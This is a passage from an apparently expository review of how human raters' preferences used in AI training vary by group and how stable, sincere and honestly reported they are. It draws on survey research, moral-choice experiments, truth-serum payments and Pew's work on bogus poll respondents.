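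In OpenAI's survey, people agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked responses using the company's rules. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This comparison is between a crowd and a company's rules, so it doesn't measure how groups within the crowd differ. The model had also learned from human preference data before it applied the rules, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. OpenAI treated the participants' views as evidence rather than as binding, and adopted only some of the changes the survey suggested.

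*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the same project's data into rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging an answer. Participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria included presenting both sides and citing real trials. The full rubrics keep conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool.

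In a test of the rubrics, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher rubric score won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The result was similar for the original and new raters. The rubrics were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, matching about 75% of its pairwise orderings.

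The two success rates are consistent if people disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of raters share the crowd's preference in a typical pair. A rubric that identifies the crowd's preference in 75% of pairs would then match 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%, of individual choices. A rubric that identified the crowd's preference in every pair would still match only 70%.

The similar result for new raters suggests that the rubrics captured more than the quirks of the people who wrote them. But the new group averaged fewer than ten people per country, and the combined figure could look much the same even if the rubrics failed in a few countries.

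### The topics that divide groups most

Some of the largest differences appear on political questions. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* compared its ten datasets with the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and found that background explained more than 70% of the variance in people's survey answers, far more than in text labelling. This gap may partly reflect what the surveys asked, since background questions in election surveys often include party loyalty, which is close to asking how someone votes.

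Groups may also rate content differently when it concerns one of them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LGBTQ people rated homophobic content as more toxic than other raters did, and White raters were more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. They expect group information to be more useful for such content than for the broad mix of comments in their own test.

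On any topic, raters can disagree most about borderline cases. In the study of sexist tweets, the odds that raters with only a high-school education would call a tweet sexist were 0.63 times the odds for more educated raters. If 50% of the more educated raters call a tweet sexist, this implies that 39% of the high-school group would, a gap of 11 points. If 95% of the more educated raters do, 92% of the high-school group would, a gap of 3 points.

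People in different countries seem to disagree much less about everyday requests, as the Meta survey found, but HUMAINE shows that age groups can still disagree about them. About 72% of its conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport and cooking. When participants judged trust, ethics and safety separately, they declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may give people little basis for judging trust, ethics and safety. A developer that wants to know whether groups disagree about safety or politics therefore has to ask about those subjects directly and show raters answers that differ.

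## Repeat and rewording tests: whether a rating records a stable preference

People sometimes rate the same item differently when they see it again or when the question is reworded. Studies that compare groups treat each rating as a record of what the rater wants, but if such changes are common, a preference dataset partly reflects chance, wording or mood, whoever the raters are.

### What survey researchers found

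Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that many ratings may not be preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude, and people may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

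Jon Krosnick described a related habit, satisficing, in 1991. A satisficing respondent thinks little and gives an answer just good enough to finish the task. The respondent may have an opinion but doesn't stop to consult it.

In 1995, Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. This helps explain why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. The preference people express can also depend on the form of the answer. In experiments from 1971, people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher score.

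Constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of settings, training on that weak preference can be reasonable. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because they contain no information about values.

### Different scores for the same answer

To see how often ratings change, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a roughly 100-point scale. The table also shows how many of these pairs passed a stricter test.

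| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Clearest inconsistencies | 44 | 78 |

PRISM raters scored chatbot answers, so two scores for the same prompt may be for different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model had written both. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may simply have liked one answer better. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from the 44 cases.

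They also state that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, described in an appendix. Pairing four answers to each of PRISM's 8,011 opening messages would produce about 48,000 pairs, so the pool probably consists largely of different answers to the same message, which raters were supposed to score differently.

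The inconsistency is harder to dismiss for the 44 exact repeats, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the rater could have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

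The researchers selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the subject. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden subjects, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. PRISM therefore provides little evidence that raters lack opinions about values.

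A score could also change because of the other answers on the screen. PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might have scored higher beside a poor answer than beside a warmer one.

### The same request in different words

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers used seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of the pairs. In the other four, they expected raters to score one prompt as more harmful. In one of these pairs, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic description of animal cruelty than the other.

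Most of the 240 inconsistent scores therefore need re-examining. In about 106 cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought raters should. The clearest inconsistencies are 47 cases where scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and 31 where the supposedly milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher. These 78 cases are 12% of the 673 pairs, and about a third of the original 240.

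Two of the equivalent prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored them 100 and 0, and the averages across all raters were 80 and 65. Another pair asked how to look for weaknesses in an app, and 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. But these differences mostly canceled out, so the averages were 48 and 49.

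Wording can make individual ratings unstable without changing the average, or it can shift the average as well. Three pairs are too few to show how often each happens. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts. A follow-up survey also found wording effects, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

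### Whether inconsistent raters change the results

Inconsistency matters more if it pushes ratings in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The less consistent half rated content 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers report that removing these raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

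In this part of the analysis, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeating or rewording them. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores three privacy prompts 20, 50 and 90 may be making careful distinctions, yet looks less consistent than one who scores them 90, 95 and 100. Strict raters may therefore look consistent partly because their scores for a harmful theme bunch near the top of the scale.

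The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In a simulation described in the appendix, panels of five raters voted on each prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of labels. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Some labels would also change if the raters were split at random, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

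They did not retrain a reward model, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve one. Filtering could introduce a new bias. If the 13-point difference reflects a real difference in how strict people are, removing the less consistent half would remove many of the more permissive raters.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a few careless people are unlikely to account for all the inconsistencies, because these persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and they vary with the wording and the type of content. But people who pass an attention check can still lose concentration later, and scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting could reflect carelessness as easily as the lack of an opinion.

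Ghafouri and colleagues agree that existing statistical tools, such as models that estimate a separate error rate for each rater, could absorb much of the inconsistency. But they argue that a single measure of noise cannot separate non-attitudes, which are answers that contain no information, from answers that depend on the wording. The distinction matters because a developer should discard non-attitudes but may be able to fix a badly worded question. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. This second argument is less convincing because the evidence for a lean comes from the doubtful 13-point comparison.

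### Repeated moral choices

Studies of kidney allocation provide a cleaner test, because researchers planned the repeats in advance. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session.

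The larger of their two studies analyzed data from 52 people. People departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three that divided opinion. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time would, if asked the same question twice, give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

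Haste does not seem to explain these changes. On all three divisive comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one of them. Accidental clicks probably explain little too, because people had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

People changed their answers most often when the choice was close, meaning that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. The model predicts this, because it assigns a 50% chance of picking either patient when their scores are equal. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving could therefore keep changing their answer without changing their values. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the outcome.

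The researchers also trained a separate model on each session to measure consistency beyond the six repeated comparisons. Models of the same person in two different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This suggests that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but part of the disagreement came from fitting models to so few answers. Even models of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, about 9 points more than models of the same real person.

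Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points when a model was trained on everyone's answers. Some of this error is unavoidable because a model can't reliably predict answers that people give inconsistently.

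People also changed in different ways. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' traits in later sessions. They may have become tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. A developer should prefer their earlier answers if they were tired, and their later ones if they had thought it through. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

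Asking for reasons can help, but it may also change the answer. In interviews about the same kind of decision, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some participants, while explaining themselves, changed their minds about which traits were relevant. Two did so when asked why a patient's dependents should matter.

Both sets of kidney studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so the preferences of doctors making real decisions might be more or less stable. An ordinary pool of online raters could also be less consistent than these participants, because Boerstler and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98%, and both teams excluded answers from people who failed attention checks.

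### When the available answers change

A consistent rater can still give a misleading answer if the task leaves out the option they want. The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group a self-driving car should kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and UK to a version with or without the option to say that the car should treat both groups equally.

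When people had to choose whether a self-driving car should save men or women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. A model trained on the forced choices would therefore learn a strong preference for saving women, even though almost everyone who could choose equal treatment preferred it.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argued that the new third option was worded too attractively because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already tested a less attractive wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% on gender, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people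 who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

Awad and colleagues also reported answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle of each slider meaning equal treatment. Visitors still favored saving younger people, larger groups and pedestrians crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the original experiment had found weak preferences, the most common answer was equal treatment. The only clear reversal was for social status, where people's choices between accidents had favored saving high-status people but the most common slider answer was equal treatment.

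The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people toward repeating those choices, but the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved the relevant slider. The format therefore seems to matter much more for some preferences than for others, and a developer can't tell which ones from forced choices alone.

Even a preference for equal treatment leaves open what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that it could mean choosing at random or always staying on course. If a woman is in the car's path, staying on course ignores her gender but gives her no chance of survival. They found that people mainly wanted the car to ignore personal characteristics, and that staying on course was more popular than choosing at random.

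Chatbot comparisons can have the same problem. If a rater dislikes both responses or sees no difference between them, a forced choice records a preference the rater doesn't have. People do use other options when they are available, as the many ties in HUMAINE showed.

### Fatigue and order

Fatigue could make answers more random, or it could shift tired raters' answers in the same direction. Keswani and colleagues found that some people used fewer traits over time, which is consistent with fatigue, but they didn't vary the workload to test whether fatigue was the cause.

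Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to look for effects of sustained stress on raters. They suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation, but they present no data from preference raters. Their evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and their estimates of the effect are illustrative.

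In one example, stress affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 points more likely to pick the validating response. A 50–50 split then becomes 53–47, which adds only 0.12 to the difference between the two responses' scores. With a weak drift penalty (τ = 0.1), a chatbot that would otherwise give the validating response half the time would give it 77% of the time. Developers could look for such a shift by checking whether raters' choices change during long sessions or after many disturbing prompts, but outsiders seldom have the records to do this.

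Experiments outside AI have shown that the order in which people see two options can also affect their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for this but did not do so. The kidney studies shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their traits. This kept order from favoring one patient, but participants may have changed some of their answers because the layout was different.

Developers can keep a simple order effect from distorting the overall result by showing each response first in half of the comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response x, and being shown first adds 10 percentage points to a response's share. Response x then gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 60%. Individual picks are still less reliable, so the developer needs more of them.

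### Why a representative sample doesn't solve the problem

Even a representative sample can give answers that don't reflect stable preferences. Bigman and Gray used samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations in age, gender and ethnicity, but people's answers still depended on whether equal treatment was an option.

Reweighting raters by background is unlikely to correct for inconsistent ratings either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in measured inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. Their measure is imperfect, and the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. But if inconsistent raters are spread across all groups, giving some groups more weight won't remove their influence.

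The harm unstable ratings do depends on whether their errors cancel out. Suppose a developer has a representative sample of raters, but half of them have no preference between responses x and y. Of the other half, 60% prefer x.

| How raters without an opinion choose | Share of all picks for x | Score of x minus score of y |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55% | +0.20 |
| 70% pick y because it is longer | 45% | −0.20 |

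Random answers make the preference look weaker than the +0.41 that the raters with opinions would produce, but they don't reverse it. In this example, a shared habit such as picking the longer response does.

Repeating some questions is a cheap way to detect random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Rewording some questions would show whether answers depend on phrasing, and a "no preference" option would let raters without an opinion say so.

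Repeat tests can't detect every problem, however. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently while judging different things. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one would also give consistent answers.

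## Payment and stakes experiments: what changes when answers have consequences

Researchers can change what people earn for an answer, or what happens because of it, to detect some of the carelessness and insincerity that repeat tests miss. If the answers change, then the usual flat pay and lack of consequences affect what a preference dataset contains.

### Paying people to take more care

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared a range of financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers did a content-analysis task, answering set questions about material so that researchers could classify it. They did better than chance overall, but their accuracy varied considerably with the task's difficulty. Combining money with a request to think about how their peers would respond improved accuracy. The other incentives generally had weak effects.

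Thinking about what other people would see may lead a worker to recheck the material on a factual question, but it could tempt a rater to give the majority's answer on a question of values. Content analysis can't show whether it would, because its questions have answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong.

The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict their peers' answers, but it pays most for answers that prove more common than predicted. In theory, this removes the temptation to side with the majority.

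### The truth serum in practice

To test this, researchers need questions where they can tell if an answer is untrue. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) showed people lists of names, brands and technical terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items did not exist. Anyone who claimed to recognize "granine", for example, was bluffing, careless or mistaken.

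In one experiment, 117 students said whether they recognized each of 60 items. Some were paid a flat 25 cents per item, and others were paid based on the truth serum. Half of each group also got an extra 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

| Payment | Real items recognized | Invented items "recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 58% | 24% |
| Flat, plus bonus for claiming | 77% | 55% |
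| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus bonus for claiming | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum roughly halved false claims when nobody had a financial reason to lie, and almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. It had little effect on claims about real items, so people weren't just denying everything. In a separate experiment, participants paid by truth serum took longer (7 minutes 23 seconds instead of 6 minutes 28 seconds), which suggests that part of the improvement came from taking more care.

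The instructions told participants that an MIT professor had invented the scoring method and that it rewarded honesty. This explanation, rather than the payments, may have reduced false claims, so Weaver and Prelec ran the survey again with 27 people who knew only that their pay depended on their own answers and other people's. These participants saw their earnings after each item and made fewer false claims as the survey went on. By the last quarter, they made about as few as people who had received the explanation. A signed oath to tell the truth was much less effective than the payments. When claiming to recognize an item earned a small bonus, people under oath claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for people paid by truth serum.

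These results are encouraging, but truth-serum payments reward honesty only while most people are honest. Weaver and Prelec also calculated truth-serum scores for a group that had received a bonus for claiming to recognize items and no truth-serum payments. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and denying it scored 0.08. A platform that introduced the truth serum into a pool where false answers were already common could reward those answers.

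Recognizing a brand is also very different from preferring one chatbot response to another, but a final experiment came closer to a value judgment. Participants voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favor. When it was hypothetical, 76% were, even though the instructions asked them to respond as if the money were real. When the vote was hypothetical but participants received a separate payment determined by the truth serum, 47% were in favor.

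A model trained on the ordinary hypothetical votes would therefore have learned the wrong majority. It is less certain that the truth serum fully corrects this. The 114 participants were split among four versions of the vote, about 28 in each, so the 3-point difference between the binding vote and the truth-serum vote has a margin of error of about 26 points. Weaver and Prelec also mention an earlier experiment by Barrage and Lee in which the truth serum reduced the gap between hypothetical and real answers without closing it.

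They expect the method to be weakest on sensitive questions. Someone may gladly give up a few dollars to avoid admitting to stigmatized behavior, and a platform that pays people according to their answers cannot easily keep those answers anonymous. They suggest that anonymity may work better than payment for such questions.

Explaining to raters exactly how honesty pays can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested one of the payment rules described earlier, which turns a score into a chance of winning a prize. Participants knew the true probability and only had to report it. When they had full information about the incentives, they gave false reports more than 40% of the time, and only 15% were consistently truthful. Weaver and Prelec similarly advise against explaining the truth serum's formula because the details may confuse people or encourage them to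 game it, though raters then have to take the developer's word that honesty pays.

### Moral choices that people think are real

In most moral datasets, the answers have no consequences. The Moral Machine used hypothetical crashes, and the kidney studies used imaginary patients. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people choose differently when they think a real victim will suffer.

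Researchers brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

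Of the students who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16% of those in the room who actually did. A Bradley-Terry model would score pressing the button 0.66 above doing nothing if fitted to the imagined choices, and 1.66 above if fitted to the real ones. Most students chose to press the button in both cases, whereas the majority changed in the donation vote, but the hypothetical answers greatly understated the size of that majority.

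Students only partly believed the real version. On average, they reported having been 55% sure that no shock would be delivered, though only 12 were completely certain and most felt very uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues also didn't assign students at random, but filled the real version first and gave the hypothetical one to the remaining students from the same pool. The two groups had almost identical average scores on ten standard moral dilemmas, so a large difference between them seems unlikely.

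Those ten dilemmas led to the experiment's best-known claim, that hypothetical answers don't predict real behavior. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one victim to save several. Each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the imaginary button by 2.14 and the real button by 1.35, but the effect for the real button was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

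This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reported statistics imply a margin of error for the real button from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, and also with the same relationship in both versions. However, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several in the dilemmas were less uncomfortable when they faced the real choice and doubted it less.

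Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that Bostyn's comparison was not the first of its kind. Real stakes changed people's choices in different ways across experiments, so a developer can't correct a dataset of hypothetical choices by adjusting every answer in the same direction. In the mouse experiment, real stakes made people more willing to hurt one victim for the sake of five. In a 2012 experiment that Bostyn and colleagues describe, real stakes made people more willing to hurt somebody for their own profit. In the donation vote, they made people less generous.

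The real choice is also not necessarily the better guide to someone's values. A student with 20 seconds to act may panic, and a person who keeps $4 may still think donating it would have been right. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do, which is a policy question, and people can sincerely support a policy they would find hard to carry out themselves. Hypothetical answers can be reasonable evidence of such opinions, but they are poor evidence of what people would do or give up, and a model trained on them should not be used to predict either.

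### Insincere answers in opt-in polls

In most preference work, raters benefit from finishing the task but are not affected by which answers they give. Opt-in online polls show the possible effects of this incentive. They recruit people through advertisements, email lists and sign-up pages, and reward them for each survey they complete. Pollsters can compare the results with random samples of the same public, which preference researchers usually lack.

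The share of Americans licensed to operate a nuclear submarine rounds to zero. But in a 2022 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic claimed to have such a license.

The same problem can distort answers about values. In a widely reported opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In January 2024, Pew asked the question with the same wording in a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. The share of young adults opposed to legal abortion was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's.

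Pollsters call people who make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". Many say yes to everything because a yes is more likely to qualify them for another paid survey. If the true rate of Holocaust denial is 3% and every bogus respondent says yes to it, a poll would show 20% among people under 30 when about 18% of those claiming to be that age are bogus.

In a 2023 comparison, errors in online opt-in polls were on average nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic people as for the population as a whole. People in these groups are not unusually dishonest. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) suggests that bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers particularly want respondents from those groups. "Are you Hispanic?" is also often a yes-or-no question, so people who always say yes are counted as Hispanic.

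Bogus respondents distort whole-population results on common opinions much less. In an earlier Pew Research Center study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), removing them lowered the US president's approval rating from 42% to 40% in one opt-in panel and from 35% to 31% in a crowdsourced sample. They made up 4% to 7% of the study's opt-in samples and 1% of its samples recruited by address, according to a Courthouse News report, *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

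### Why weighting can make this worse

Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of a target population, but only 100 of 1,000 survey respondents claim to be that young. Twenty of the 100 are bogus and say yes to every question. The other 980 respondents are sincere, and 3% of them hold an extreme opinion.

| | Share of total weight held by bogus respondents | Estimated share holding the opinion |
|---|---|---|
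| Whole sample, unweighted | 2% | 4.9% |
| Whole sample, weighted by age | 4% | 6.9% |
| People who claim to be under 30 | 20% | 22.4% |

Young people appear underrepresented, so everyone who claims to be young gets a weight of 2. This doubles the influence of the bogus respondents as well as the real young people. The correction moves the estimate further from the truth, even though the weighted sample's age profile now matches the population's.

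Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024), in *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, trace the failure to an assumption in the theory of weighting. Weights can correct for who took part if those people answered accurately. Bogus respondents give false answers both to the survey question and about the traits used for weighting. In a published reply to comments on the paper, Kennedy and colleagues add that more sophisticated adjustment methods have only marginally improved opt-in samples, possibly for this reason.

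Preference raters choose between two responses, so they can't say yes to everything. If the order is random, a bogus rater who always picks the first response will favor each response about half the time, which weakens the group's measured preference without reversing it. If 20% of a group's raters were bogus, an 80% preference would appear as 74% and a 55% preference as 54%, which could hide a real difference between that group and others. Safety ratings are more vulnerable to bogus raters because they often use yes-or-no questions. In DICES, one yes was enough for an unsafe rating, so a rater who always said yes would have flagged every conversation.

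Pew's figures come from general opt-in surveys in the US, so they don't measure how common bogus raters are on Prolific or in a data vendor's workforce. But they show that matching the census doesn't make a demographic profile trustworthy if nobody checked what people said about themselves.

### Screening out careless raters

*No Easy Fix* (Mercer, 2026) tried three ways of finding and removing bogus respondents in an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults.

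The first was a set of trap questions with only one believable answer. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew had made up. The second was a commercial prescreening service that checked for problems such as irrelevant written answers and shared internet addresses. The third method kept only people who gave a name and address that could be matched to a national file of registered voters.

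| Screening method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Irrelevant or otherwise problematic written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Prescreening service | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Match to voter file | 64% | 12% | Almost unchanged |

Trap questions did well, with few respondents lost. But part of their success comes from how it was measured, because trap questions catch people when they say yes, and the second measure counts people who say yes a lot. The written answers are a more independent test, and they improved less.

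Matching people to official records made the sample worse, although it sounds like the strictest check. About half of the respondents declined to give their contact details. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed, so the method had mostly removed sincere people who valued their privacy.

Cleaner data did not make every estimate more accurate either. The survey overstated support for the Democrats in the 2024 presidential election, and all three methods made this slightly worse. Mercer explains that bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, so their false answers had partly offset the overstatement.

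### Whether the checks reward honesty or conformity

An attention check that asks whether raters have been to the space station doesn't screen them by their opinions. But a rater can answer it correctly and then choose between responses without reading them, so preference datasets often need a different kind of check. A common solution is to mix in hidden test comparisons with an answer key. Like paying raters for correct answers, this works for facts, but on tone, caution or politics it rewards raters for agreeing with the developer.

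Suppose a pool is half group A and half group B, as in the earlier example where 80% of A and 30% of B prefer response x. The developer hides ten test comparisons among the tasks and keeps raters who choose the answer the developer considers right on at least eight. Everyone reads carefully and answers honestly, but members of A agree with the developer's taste 90% of the time and members of B 70% of the time. About 93% of A will pass, but only 38% of B. The filtered pool is then 71% A, and 65% of it prefers x, compared with 55% of the original pool. The developer believes the filter has made the data cleaner, but it has added a 10-point sampling error to a pool that had none.

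Hidden tests don't work when ordinary users choose between two responses to their own questions, because the developer doesn't control what they ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose inferring care from the choices themselves. The platform generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Careful users should pick the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random will pick it half the time. The assumed relationship is

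P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time has an η of 1, one who does so 60% of the time has an η of 0.5, and one who does so half the time has an η of 0. The platform then trains only on the choices of users whose η is high enough. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting models in their numerical experiments.

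The method needs a fairly long record for each user. Suppose μ is 70%. A platform that keeps only users who picked the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20 would reject 11% of fully attentive users and keep 25% of those who clicked at random.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers can't separate attentiveness from taste using the choices alone. Cai and Li give an example in which a fully attentive user with a μ of 60% makes the same choices as a mostly inattentive one with a μ of 100%. To tell them apart, they assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With 30 labels, the margin of error would be about 16 points, and the estimate would reflect the experts' preferences.

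The method can count differences in taste as carelessness. For example, careful members of group A might prefer the stronger model's responses 80% of the time and careful members of group B 60% of the time, perhaps because B likes the weaker model's plainer style. With μ set at 70%, the method would rate A as fully attentive and B as half attentive, and a strict cut-off would remove most of B. Cai and Li suggest grouping users into clusters or taking their prompts into account when μ varies. That would help, but a cluster of users who all click at random would look the same as a cluster of careful users with no preference between the two models.

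Developers can look for this kind of damage by comparing how often different groups fail a check, but the result may be hard to interpret. In Mercer's survey, trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than White respondents. Mercer concludes that many of them were bogus respondents who had falsely claimed to be Hispanic, in which case removing them was right. If test comparisons about tone or politics produced the same gap, the developer could equally be removing real members of the group for their opinions. To find out which, the developer would need to verify raters' backgrounds independently of what they reported.

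## Training experiments: models built from different sets of raters

Differences in how groups of people rate responses may not change the finished model in ways a user would notice. To find out whether they do, researchers train separate models on different groups' ratings, keeping the responses and training method the same.

### One group's ratings at a time

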